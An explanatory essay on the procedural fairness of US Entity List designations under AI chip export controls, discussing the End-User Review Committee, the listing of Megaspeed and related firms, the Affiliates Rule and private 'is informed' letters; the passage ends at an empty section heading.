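# Due Process in Listing and Delisting Companies under AI Chip Export Controls

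## What listing a company does and what due process asks for

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad without government permission. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips, which developers use to train and run large AI models, partly by naming companies. Its main instrument for this is the Entity List, which publicly names foreign parties that nobody may supply with US-controlled items without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, publishes the list, and a committee of several departments votes on the names. Due process means the procedural protection that a government owes to those it is about to harm or has just harmed. Its core is that the government tells them the case against them, hears their answer and lets someone impartial check the result. Companies, officials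 and legal scholars disagree about how much of this a listed company should get.

In November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Diversion means passing controlled goods to a user or use that the license rules forbid. BIS did not say that any diversion had taken place. The chief target was Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that had been a major customer of the chip designer Nvidia. Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues" against it (Liang, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over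 chip rerouting risks*, 2026).

### Controls on products, countries and companies

Most export controls apply to products, destinations or uses rather than to named parties. BIS's product controls restrict chips above set performance thresholds, under the classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It exempts shipments to US-headquartered companies, subject to reporting. The rule also controls a use, requiring a license for chips bound for any data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms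 embargo, such as China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS can write rules of this kind without knowing anything about a particular firm, but to list a company it has to make a judgment based on evidence about that company. Listing raises questions of due process because that judgment may be mistaken.

A listing's license requirement applies on top of product and country rules. When BIS listed Megaspeed, sellers already needed a license to ship advanced chips to it in Singapore, because the country rule had taken effect days earlier. The listing extended the requirement to everything under the Export Administration Regulations, the BIS rulebook, including ordinary American software and office equipment. Delisting lifts only this extra requirement and leaves the product and country rules in place, as the Bureau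 of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, point out.

A listing does more harm to a company when it cuts off AI chips than when it cuts off most other goods. Developers want more of these chips than manufacturers can supply, Nvidia sells most of the leading ones, and US rules also reach foreign manufacturers that use American components, tools or software. A listed company therefore has few other suppliers, which also makes the control attractive to the government. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that access to large-scale computing power could help an adversary develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper about using chips as a tool of AI policy, still calls cutting off access "a blunt instrument", partly because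 it encourages smuggling and the growth of a rival supply chain.

### What happens to the listed company's suppliers

Listing a company restricts those who sell to it and gives the company no order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells sellers that "you may not, without a license from BIS, export, reexport, or transfer" the items named in the company's entry. The company keeps its property and may continue trading. American firms may still deal with it if no controlled item is involved, and a bank may wire it money if the payment is unconnected to an unlawful export. But BIS tells exporters to treat any kind of transaction with a listed party as a "Red Flag" that calls for caution.

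A seller who wants to go ahead applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application under the policy written into the company's entry. The most common policy is a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. The milder alternative is case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters who meet security, testing and production conditions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Entries also differ in scope. The presumption of denial covers all items for Megaspeed, but for SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, it covers only items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometers or below.

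A listing legally requires suppliers to ask for a license, but in practice many just stop selling, and they stop more widely than the law requires. The best evidence comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), which matched BIS lists with data on who supplies whom. *Securing Technological Leadership* compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had listed with similar suppliers in the same industry and size class. After a listing, the affected suppliers were more likely to drop the listed customer, as intended, but they were also more likely to drop unlisted Chinese customers and less likely to take on new ones, probably because they feared that an unlisted buyer would resell to a listed one. The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than would otherwise be expected, a loss in market value of about $857 million for the average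 firm and $130 billion in total.

Two cautions apply to these figures. The study pools the Entity List with two smaller BIS lists, so it does not isolate the effect of an Entity listing. The Chinese targets also found new domestic suppliers and bought more from foreign firms outside the reach of US rules, which would be harder for a buyer of the most advanced AI chips.

The penalties for violations explain much of the suppliers' caution, since refusing an uncertain order is easier than risking a large fine. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the transactions and the most the statute allows. After BIS listed a customer, the company had moved assembly work to South Korea to avoid losing business, and had misjudged whether the machines still counted as American. The German company Bosch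 paid about $36 million over sensors and software for Huawei, which were made in Germany but fell under US rules because of the equipment used to make them. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports that six of the seven export enforcement actions in roughly the first half of 2026 arose from Entity List violations.

Suppliers may stop selling to a company even before it is listed. In May 2025, BIS investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, seventeen months before the government named the company. Megaspeed had no official decision to contest in the meantime.

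### How large the list is and who is on it

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might feed programs for weapons of mass destruction. It later widened the grounds for listing to cover activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, and the list grew. The Wire China (2020) put it at close to 1,300 companies in May 2020. The bank MUFG (2023) counted nearly 2,500 entities and sub-entities through July 2023, and the research firm Kharon reported more than 3,400 entities in September 2025. These counts use slightly different units, so the rate of growth is only approximate. Crosignani and colleagues found that 1,120 Chinese entries across the three BIS lists came down to 732 separate entities once aliases were combined.

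China accounts for much of the increase. The government added almost 1,000 Chinese companies between President Trump's first inauguration and September 2025, according to The Wire China (2025). In December 2024 it added 140 companies at once, nearly all based in China and many of them makers of chipmaking tools (Kurtenbach, 2024, *U.S. adds 140 firms to list of Chinese technology companies*). Huawei, which designs AI chips as well as telecommunications equipment, has been on the list since May 2019. SMIC is also listed, and Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics was added in September 2025.

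From 2018 to 2024, BIS made additions to the list every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher, but after October 2025 it made none for at least eight months. The interagency committee had approved adding more than 100 further companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The administration held back publication to avoid angering Beijing, according to Reuters's sources in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a story carried by the Miami Herald. A company's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the government thinks it harmless.

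### Three lists that are easy to confuse

The Entity List restricts what a foreign company can obtain from sellers who are subject to US export rules. The Section 1260H list, which the Pentagon issues each year, names "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States and mainly affects their reputation and access to defense money. It held 188 names after the June 8, 2026 update, and a ban on defense procurement from them was due to take effect on June 30, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). The Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List is the harshest of the three because it freezes the listed party's property within US reach and forbids Americans nearly all dealings with that party.

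One corporate group can appear on different lists for different reasons. SMIC is on both the Entity List and the Section 1260H list. Alibaba joined the Section 1260H list in June 2026 together with Baidu and Tencent (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026), but the November addition to the Entity List named only its subsidiary Apex. *Challenging National Security List Designations in U.S. Courts* (Shi, 2026) treats all three lists as "de facto sanctions" of varying severity and finds that getting off any of them is extremely difficult. However, the lists rest on different statutes, which give a listed company very different access to the courts.

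### The parts of due process

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from depriving a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". A foreign company may not be able to invoke that clause. Even if it can't, we can still judge whether a listing procedure is fair and likely to catch mistakes by looking at seven things.

The first two elements of due process are notice and reasons. Notice means that the company learns of the listing, if possible before it takes effect. Advance notice gives a company time to clear up a mistaken identity, but it also gives a smuggler time to stock up before the restrictions apply. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the Entity List, allows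 BIS to make such changes without prior notice and comment. Reasons have to be specific enough for the company to answer. A company told that it poses a "significant risk" of diversion can do little more than deny it. If the government alleges that certain servers left a certain building in a certain month, the company can produce the shipping records.

Access to evidence matters even when the accusation is clear, because the accusation may still rest on a bad document or an unreliable informant. Secrecy limits this access, and governments usually offer at most an unclassified record, the part they can show without exposing sources. A chance to reply means the company can present its own evidence to someone who has to consider it. An independent reviewer is a person or court that took no part in the original decision and has the power to change it.

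Delay harms a listed company because the license requirement stays in force while officials consider its request for removal. The removal procedure has to serve both companies that the government listed by mistake and companies that it listed rightly but that have since changed their owners, customers or controls. A procedure that only corrects errors gives the second group no reason to reform.

### Penalty or precaution

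How much of this a company should get depends largely on how one views a listing. One view is that it is a penalty. A listed company can lose its suppliers and its reputation, and the government often bases a listing on past conduct, as when BIS listed Huawei for violating US sanctions on Iran. BIS sometimes uses similar language. Its November 2026 chip rule mentions Entity List designations among the "consequences" it will consider when foreign parties take part in evasion. On this view, a government should prove that a company did something before harming the company for it. Shi does not demand a trial, but wants meaningful reasons and ordinary judicial review as a baseline.

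On the other view, a listing is a preventive judgment. The regulation covers parties that "pose a significant risk" of becoming involved in harmful activities, and BIS says a company need not have broken the export rules to be listed. The government withdraws permission to trade in sensitive goods, but it imprisons no one and takes no property. It acts before the harm because it cannot recall a chip that has reached a military laboratory. Procurement networks can also move before the government has gathered proof. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy electronics for Iranian weapons and which had changed its name by 2022 and again by 2024. A listing also warns honest suppliers, who may not know what business an obscure company is really in, as one of Reuters' sources pointed out in the Malay Mail's (2026) version of the DeepSeek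 story.

Alibaba's answer in November fits only the first view. It said that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips, which could be true without refuting a claim about future risk. No company can prove that it will never divert anything, so a bare assertion of risk is almost impossible to rebut. But a company can contest the facts from which officials infer the risk. Liang reports, for instance, that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, pledged computer equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for contractual obligations. Such a pledge might be a channel for chips or routine finance, and the parties to it are well placed to show which. Pagano takes a similar position in *Contrary to National Security*. He defends the Entity List as a precise and effective tool, and asks BIS to disclose more of the "specific and articulable facts" that it must already have before it lists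 anyone.

The argument from speed is strong in some cases and weak in others. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and listed the company in late 2026. Diplomacy delayed the listing of DeepSeek and the other approved companies. Officials had months in which to question these firms, though a defender of the present system would answer that a quiet delay is safer because a warning gives the company time to move its hardware. That is a fair reason to list first and hear the company later, but it doesn't justify withholding the hearing once the listing is public and suppliers have stopped selling to the company. To justify that, the government has to rely on the need for secrecy.

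## How a company is put on the US Entity List

The United States adds a company to the Entity List by amending a regulation. A committee of government departments votes in private to add the company, and BIS then publishes its name in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The company has no part in the procedure before publication.

### From proposal to publication

The End-User Review Committee (ERC), which decides on listings, is made up of representatives of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an annex to the export regulations, sets out how the ERC works. Any member department may propose a company to the chair, who must circulate the proposal to the other members. The Defense Department can therefore start a case even if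 Commerce would prefer not to.

The members must vote within 30 days of a proposal's circulation unless they all agree to wait, so any one department can block a postponement. Adding a company takes a simple majority, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. If each department casts one vote, three departments can list a company whether or not the Treasury takes part.

A department that disagrees with the result can take the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. The State Department could do this, for example, to fight a listing that would upset an ally. A case also moves up if the members don't reach a majority by the deadline. Companies can't use this route, even if the ERC has confused them with another firm.

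The ERC decides which name to list, which section of the regulations justifies the listing, which items will need a license and how BIS will treat license applications. The procedure does not require the ERC to publish the facts behind its decision.

A final decision counts as clearance from every member department, including any that voted against it, and BIS drafts the amendment to the Entity List. The procedure sets a deadline for the vote but not for publishing the amendment, so the administration could hold back the listings of DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies after the ERC had approved them.

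The restrictions take effect as soon as BIS publishes a listing. BIS filed the Megaspeed rule for public inspection, the Federal Register's preview before printing, at 4:15 p.m. Washington time on November 23, 2026. The restrictions applied from that day, two days before the printed version, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rule. A savings clause exempted goods already on their way under real orders, provided the shipment was complete by December 23. The clause protects suppliers who shipped in good faith but gives the listed company no time to reply.

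### The legal test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* (2008) introduced the current test, now in 15 CFR 744.11(b). The End-User Review Committee (ERC) may list a foreign party when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has been involved, is involved or poses a "significant risk" of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The activities need not involve American goods. The ERC cannot use the test against US persons.

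"Specific and articulable facts" are particular facts that officials can put into words, so a hunch is not enough. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) for what a police officer needs to stop and frisk someone, which is less than an arrest requires. "Reasonable cause to believe" is likewise generally a lower standard of proof than "more likely than not."

The regulation gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing:

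- supporting people engaged in terrorism;
- strengthening the military, or the ability to support terrorism, of a government that the State Department has designated a repeated sponsor of terrorism;
- making, transferring or servicing conventional weapons in a way that harms US interests, or supplying the parts, technology or money for it;
- preventing an end-use check, in which officials verify who has the goods and what they are doing with them, by refusing access, withholding information or giving false answers;
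- conduct that "poses a risk of violating" the export regulations, if it is worrying enough that reviewing shipments in advance would help BIS to prevent violations.

These examples are illustrative, and the ERC may act on conduct that resembles none of them. Chip diversion most closely fits the example about violating the export regulations, where the test is very broad. Officials do not have to show that a company diverted chips, or even that it probably will. They need only reasonable cause to believe there is a significant risk that it will engage in conduct that poses a risk of a violation. The main limit on the ERC is that it must have specific facts, and at this stage only officials check whether the file contains any.

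When BIS proposed the test in 2007, one commenter called the proposal imprecise and the process dubious. Others asked BIS to limit the example about violations to imminent and serious ones. BIS refused because it thought it unwise to declare some violations less serious in advance. It added that it had a separate tool for imminent violations, the temporary denial order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded some smaller points. Under the final wording, an end-use check that could not be completed counts against a company only if the company's own conduct contributed to the failure. BIS also answered requests for more openness by publishing the procedure of the End-User Review Committee (ERC), including how it votes, but companies still had no right to see what the committee votes on.

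### No notice, no hearing, no file

A listing takes the form of a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, normally requires an agency to announce a proposed rule, let the public comment and wait before putting the rule into force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) skipped these steps in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the January 2025 rule that listed 16 companies. It relied on the exemption in ECRA and on the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for military and foreign affairs functions, treating each as sufficient on its own.

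The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes takes public comments on export rules. When it issued its country rule for advanced chips on November 19, 2026, it put the rule into force immediately but gave the public 60 days to respond. Taking comments after a listing takes effect would likewise keep the advantage of surprise. Public comment would still be a poor substitute for a hearing, because it does not entitle the company to see the evidence.

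The ERC's procedure gives a company no role until after it is listed, when it may write to the chair and ask for removal. Before then, the company does not see the proposal or the evidence, or learn how the members voted. No one taking part in the decision has the job of arguing the company's side. A department may oppose a listing for diplomatic or commercial reasons, and that can lead to a real argument, but no member has to check whether an informant is reliable or whether two firms with similar names are the same company.

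An end-use check is the closest thing to a hearing in this process. The company can show inspectors its servers and shipping papers, and a truthful company may clear itself that way. But the inspectors are there to gather evidence for the government, and the company has to guess what they suspect. It can also be listed for obstructing them.

### The reasons BIS has published for AI chip listings

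A newly listed company has only the Federal Register text to respond to. The January 2025 rule is a fairly detailed example. It covers 14 companies in China and two in Singapore, and most of their names belong to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. BIS gave one paragraph of reasons for all 16. It said the companies had supported or contributed to the development of advanced computing chips that further China's work on weapons and high-tech surveillance. According to BIS, they also supplied "Chinese public security end users" and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei".

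A company could answer some of these allegations. It can check its sales records for police customers, but it may find some, and selling to them may be legal in China. A chip designer can't credibly deny that it develops chips, but it might dispute the link to weapons. That link depends on what other people did with the chips, however, and BIS named no weapons program or buyer. The allegation about Huawei is the most serious for an AI chip company, since BIS had listed Huawei years before. It is also the hardest to rebut, because BIS mentioned no chip, shipment or date in the paragraph.

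The shared paragraph also leaves unclear whether each of the 16 companies did everything it describes or whether the description fits only the group as a whole. This is a problem for the smaller firms, such as PowerAir, one of the two Singapore companies. PowerAir shares neither a name nor an address with the Sophgo companies, and BIS did not explain in the rule what PowerAir had done or how it was connected with them, so PowerAir would have to deny everything in the paragraph to be safe.

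The rule also gives two different names for one of the companies. BIS reported that the ERC had approved the addition of "Chengdu Suanfeng Technology", but the legally binding entry reads "Chengdu Suanze Technology". The entry lists no alias linking the two names, and "Suanfeng" appears as an alias of a different company, in Fujian. Both names may belong to one Chengdu firm, or one may be a drafting error. If the company had seen its entry even a day in advance, it could have told BIS which explanation was correct.

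BIS was vaguer in the summary of its December 2024 rule, which described all 140 companies as involved with advanced chips "and/or" chipmaking equipment, "and/or" as having supported Military-Civil Fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). This wording allows seven combinations, so a toolmaker could not tell from the summary whether it was listed for its products, its dealings with the Chinese state or both.

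The published ground for listing Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it is narrower but even less detailed. It specifies the kind of goods and the feared event, the "diversion of advanced computing commodities to unauthorized end uses or end users", but no recipient, whereas the January 2025 paragraph named Huawei. 日本時事新聞 notes that the rule gives no example of diversion, names no counterparties and does not state which company took part in which deal.

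BIS may have strong evidence for a listing even when the published reason is short, such as shipping records, intercepted messages or testimony. But neither the company nor the public can judge the strength of that evidence by reading the rule, and in all three cases the text is too general for a company to answer with a document that would settle the matter.

### Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it

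Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). BIS listed the Singapore company, its parent Swiftdata and a Thai subsidiary, as well as three companies that it placed under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. The seventh company listed was Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix.

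In mid-November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments described the investigation in a joint statement, which Bot Mutiny summarizes. Commerce had opened the investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. The request for Nvidia's sales records followed in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents went to Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers for an end-use check, and they also questioned Alice Huang, the company's chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. BIS published the listing on November 23, 2026.

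The government had collected sales records, visited the premises and questioned the chief executive, but the published reason for the listing includes nothing it learned. It is also somewhat unclear what the companies are accused of. In its filing, as Liang quotes it, BIS used the standard wording that the US government had found the companies to be "acting contrary to" American security or foreign policy interests, which describes present conduct. But the specific reason BIS gave is only a "significant risk" of future or current involvement in diversion. A company that proved it was doing nothing wrong today would rebut the finding about present conduct but not the claim that it might take part in diversion later.

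Details in the entries may explain why BIS treated most of the seven companies as one network. Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed have the same three addresses, one of them in a commercial complex in the Malaysian state of Johor, where MSFusion has the neighboring unit. The Singapore and Thai Megaspeed companies share the alias 7Road International, Megaspeed's former name. These overlaps are decent evidence that the companies are connected, but not that any of them diverted chips.

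Malaysia's trade ministry reportedly disputes one of the entries. 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026) relays a report that the ministry recognizes only MSFusion and Speedmatrix as Malaysian and has no record of PT Megaspeed operating or renting space in a Malaysian data center. The site could not find the ministry's original statement, so the report should be read with some caution. The objection is plausible because "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian limited company. But BIS may not have made a mistake, since it sorts the list by destination and PT Megaspeed's entry gives Malaysian addresses. A letter to the company or the ministry before publication would probably have resolved the question.

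Malaysia nevertheless acted on the listing within a day. The ministry said its investment agency would advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). This advice goes well beyond the US license requirement, which covers the supply of controlled items. A company can lose its premises abroad because of a finding that neither it nor the foreign government has been able to examine.

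Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls, according to 蕃新聞. On November 12, eleven days before the listing, the company announced that it had hired an American law firm to count all its graphics processors and check its compliance independently. It did not respond when Liang asked for comment on the listing.

A full count of the chips would be useful evidence against the suspicion that Megaspeed shipped some of them to China, but it would do little to rebut a suspicion that forbidden customers used them remotely while the chips were in a Malaysian data center. The phrase "unauthorized end uses or end users" could cover either, so Megaspeed's lawyers can't know whether their inventory addresses the case against the company. Outsiders also have reasons to doubt the company. Reporters who went to Swiftdata's registered address in November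 found an interior design firm there, and it is unclear where the sole director of Megaspeed and Swiftdata is.

BIS has not explained why the listing took until November 2026. The pause in additions that Koren and Spicher describe accounts for part of the delay, since the Megaspeed rule was the first addition of 2026. The only two other rules BIS published about the list that year, both in August, shortened it. But the pause cannot explain the delay in the months just after the site check, because BIS was still adding companies in September and October 2025.

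The criminal investigation may have contributed to the delay, if prosecutors wanted to secure witnesses and documents before the government acted in public. Secrecy was a weaker reason to wait by then, since Megaspeed had known of the inquiry from the day the agents arrived. Nvidia had also stopped selling to the company that June, which made a listing less urgent. The announcement came within weeks of press reports about close ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang. This timing suggests that publicity hastened the decision, but no official has said so. The ERC's 30-day limit doesn't help in judging the delay, because it runs only from the day the chair circulates a proposal, and published accounts give no date for the proposal or the vote.

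The investigations continue in both countries. The Commerce and Justice Departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24 that inquiries there were still under way. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges. If prosecutors bring charges, they will have to prove them beyond reasonable doubt, and Megaspeed will see the evidence against it. The listing does not end automatically if prosecutors never bring charges.

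## Restrictions that reach a company without listing it by name

BIS can also cut a company off from AI chips without making any finding about its conduct. It may restrict the company because of who owns it or where its headquarters are, or it may write privately to the company's supplier.

### Ownership by listed companies

Until September 2025, listing a company restricted its branch offices in the same country, which are legally part of the company, but not its subsidiaries, which are separate firms, unless BIS listed them too. As BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025), a listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until officials found and listed it.

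BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50 percent or more, directly or through other firms. The Treasury has long applied the same threshold to its SDN List.

Suppose two listed companies, Alpha and Beta, own 30 and 25 percent of Gamma, a data center operator. Neither has a majority, but the rule adds their stakes together, and 55 percent is enough to restrict Gamma. If the owners' entries differ, Gamma gets the stricter terms. Alpha's entry might require a license for every item under the export regulations, with a presumption of denial, while Beta's requires one only for items on the government's catalog of sensitive goods, with case-by-case review. Gamma would then face Alpha's terms, even if Alpha held the smaller stake.

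The restriction also passes down a chain of ownership. If Gamma owns half of another firm, Delta, the rule restricts Delta as well, although Alpha and Beta's combined economic interest in Delta is only 27.5 percent (half of 55). If Beta sold six percentage points of its stake in Gamma, the two shareholders' combined stake would fall to 49 percent and the automatic restriction would end, but chip sellers would still have to treat the listed shareholders as a red flag. Gamma can gain or lose access to chips through a share sale in which it took no part, and can also lose access because BIS lists one of its existing shareholders.

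Under this rule the supplier decides whether Gamma is restricted, and BIS need not know that Gamma exists. The supplier must find out who owns its customer and is strictly liable, so an honest mistake is no defense. If it knows that a listed company has a stake but can't establish how large the stake is, it has to resolve the doubt, get a license or find an exception before it ships.

Tracing a customer's ownership can be hard work. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace a complex network of companies connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. If a supplier applies for a license and BIS finds that listed owners hold less than half of the customer, BIS returns the application with a note that no license is necessary. This corrects a supplier's mistake about ownership, but only if the supplier thinks the sale is worth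 an application.

### How an affiliate can ask to be excluded

Gamma has no entry of its own to contest, but under the rule an affiliate could ask the ERC to modify its owner's entry to exclude the affiliate. Gamma would write to the ERC's chair, as a listed company does when it asks for removal, and argue that it poses no significant risk of diverting goods to its owners. BIS wrote of modifying the relevant "entry or entries", so Gamma might have to get both Alpha's and Beta's changed. BIS expected about 30 such requests a year.

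The request at least concerns a fairly definite question, because Gamma knows which owners worry the government and can show that they have no access to its servers, no say in its purchasing and no seats on its board. But the ERC can grant an exclusion only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep Gamma restricted even though none had to present evidence against it.

BIS did not apply the Affiliates Rule to its denial orders, which bar named parties from taking part in US exports. It explained that it already had a procedure for adding related persons to these orders, with notice and an opportunity to respond. It also excluded the Unverified List, which names buyers whose use of American goods officials could not check, because a buyer's subsidiaries might not meet the standard for that list.

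The same objection applies less strongly to the Entity List, because a listed majority owner does make it more likely that a subsidiary's chips will be diverted, whereas a company's failed check has no bearing on its subsidiary. The procedure for denial orders is harder for BIS to dismiss. BIS could notify the affiliates it knows about, although it can't notify a shell company it hasn't yet discovered.

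### The suspension of the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it, effective November 10, 2025. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) provided for the rule to return automatically a year later. Days before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS had announced no further change by early December 2026, so the rule will return in January unless BIS acts again. The public submitted 29 comments on the rule in 2025, and BIS has put off considering them until a later rulemaking.

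The timing has followed diplomacy between the United States and China. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of their trade truce. China suspended its own export controls on 16 American entities for the same two months, and its commerce ministry attributed this to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

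An affiliate can do little to prepare for the rule's return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's published regulation on removal requests shows that the suspension also covers the provision for exclusion requests, so Gamma has no formal way to seek an exclusion before January.

BIS listed Megaspeed and the six other companies individually while the rule was suspended. The rule would have made only some of those listings unnecessary. Once BIS had listed Megaspeed, the rule could have automatically covered its Thai subsidiary, but not its parent, Swiftdata, because restrictions pass only from owners to the companies they own. The rule would not have covered Apex through Alibaba either, because Alibaba is not on the Entity List.

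### Private letters to suppliers

The export regulations allow BIS to tell a supplier, by individual notice, that a particular sale or kind of sale needs a license. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS must see an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will go to a forbidden use or user, but the provisions do not repeat the Entity List's requirement of specific and articulable facts. A senior BIS official can authorize the letter without an ERC vote. BIS does not have to publish the letter, which binds only the supplier that receives it.

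Nvidia disclosed one such notice in a securities filing of April 15, 2025. Six days earlier, the government had told it that it needed a license to sell China the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier limits. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion that quarter. Reuters reported that Nvidia had not warned at least some of its major Chinese customers, who still expected deliveries by the end of the year.

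The H20 notice covered a product and a region and involved no accusation against a particular customer, but a letter can follow much more directly from suspicion of one company. In October 2024, Reuters reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, which BIS later listed, because a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC an investigation report. In November, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had written to TSMC telling it to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to customers in China, and that TSMC had told the affected customers their deliveries would stop.

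A customer in this position learns what its supplier chooses to pass on. It has no right to see the letter BIS sent the supplier, so it may not know whether BIS suspects it, suspects another buyer or has restricted the product for everyone in its country. Sophgo had to defend itself to its manufacturer, which had reason to be cautious and could not change the government's decision. Because the customer isn't listed, it cannot petition for removal. Its supplier can apply for a license, and the customer's evidence reaches BIS if the supplier includes it.

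The advantage of a letter is that BIS can stop a shipment within days and write a general rule afterwards. Secrecy is a weaker justification, because a customer whose chips stop arriving will guess that something is wrong. BIS would then lose little by telling the customer at least whether the restriction concerns it individually.

### Headquarters and remote access

Before May 31, 2026, BIS already required a license for advanced AI chips going to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer was located. The requirement therefore covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. When BIS confirmed the control's reach on that date, Trump administration officials disagreed about whether it had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

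The same Chinese company could still rent someone else's chips. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export under its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule of November 19, 2026 narrowed that position. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

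Under that rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide computing power above a threshold to companies with such headquarters. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that share work as one system count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings.

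Exporters, chip manufacturers and data centers all have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the countries concerned. These checks go further than the legal test, which depends on where a company is headquartered. A data center has to ask about a customer's Chinese minority investor, for example, even though that investor does not move the customer's headquarters to China.

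If the data center starts to supply a covered customer above the threshold after the chips arrive, it needs a license then. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that operators already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legality of earlier deployments, so operators may also have to worry about past business they thought was lawful.

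### What a wrongly classified customer can do

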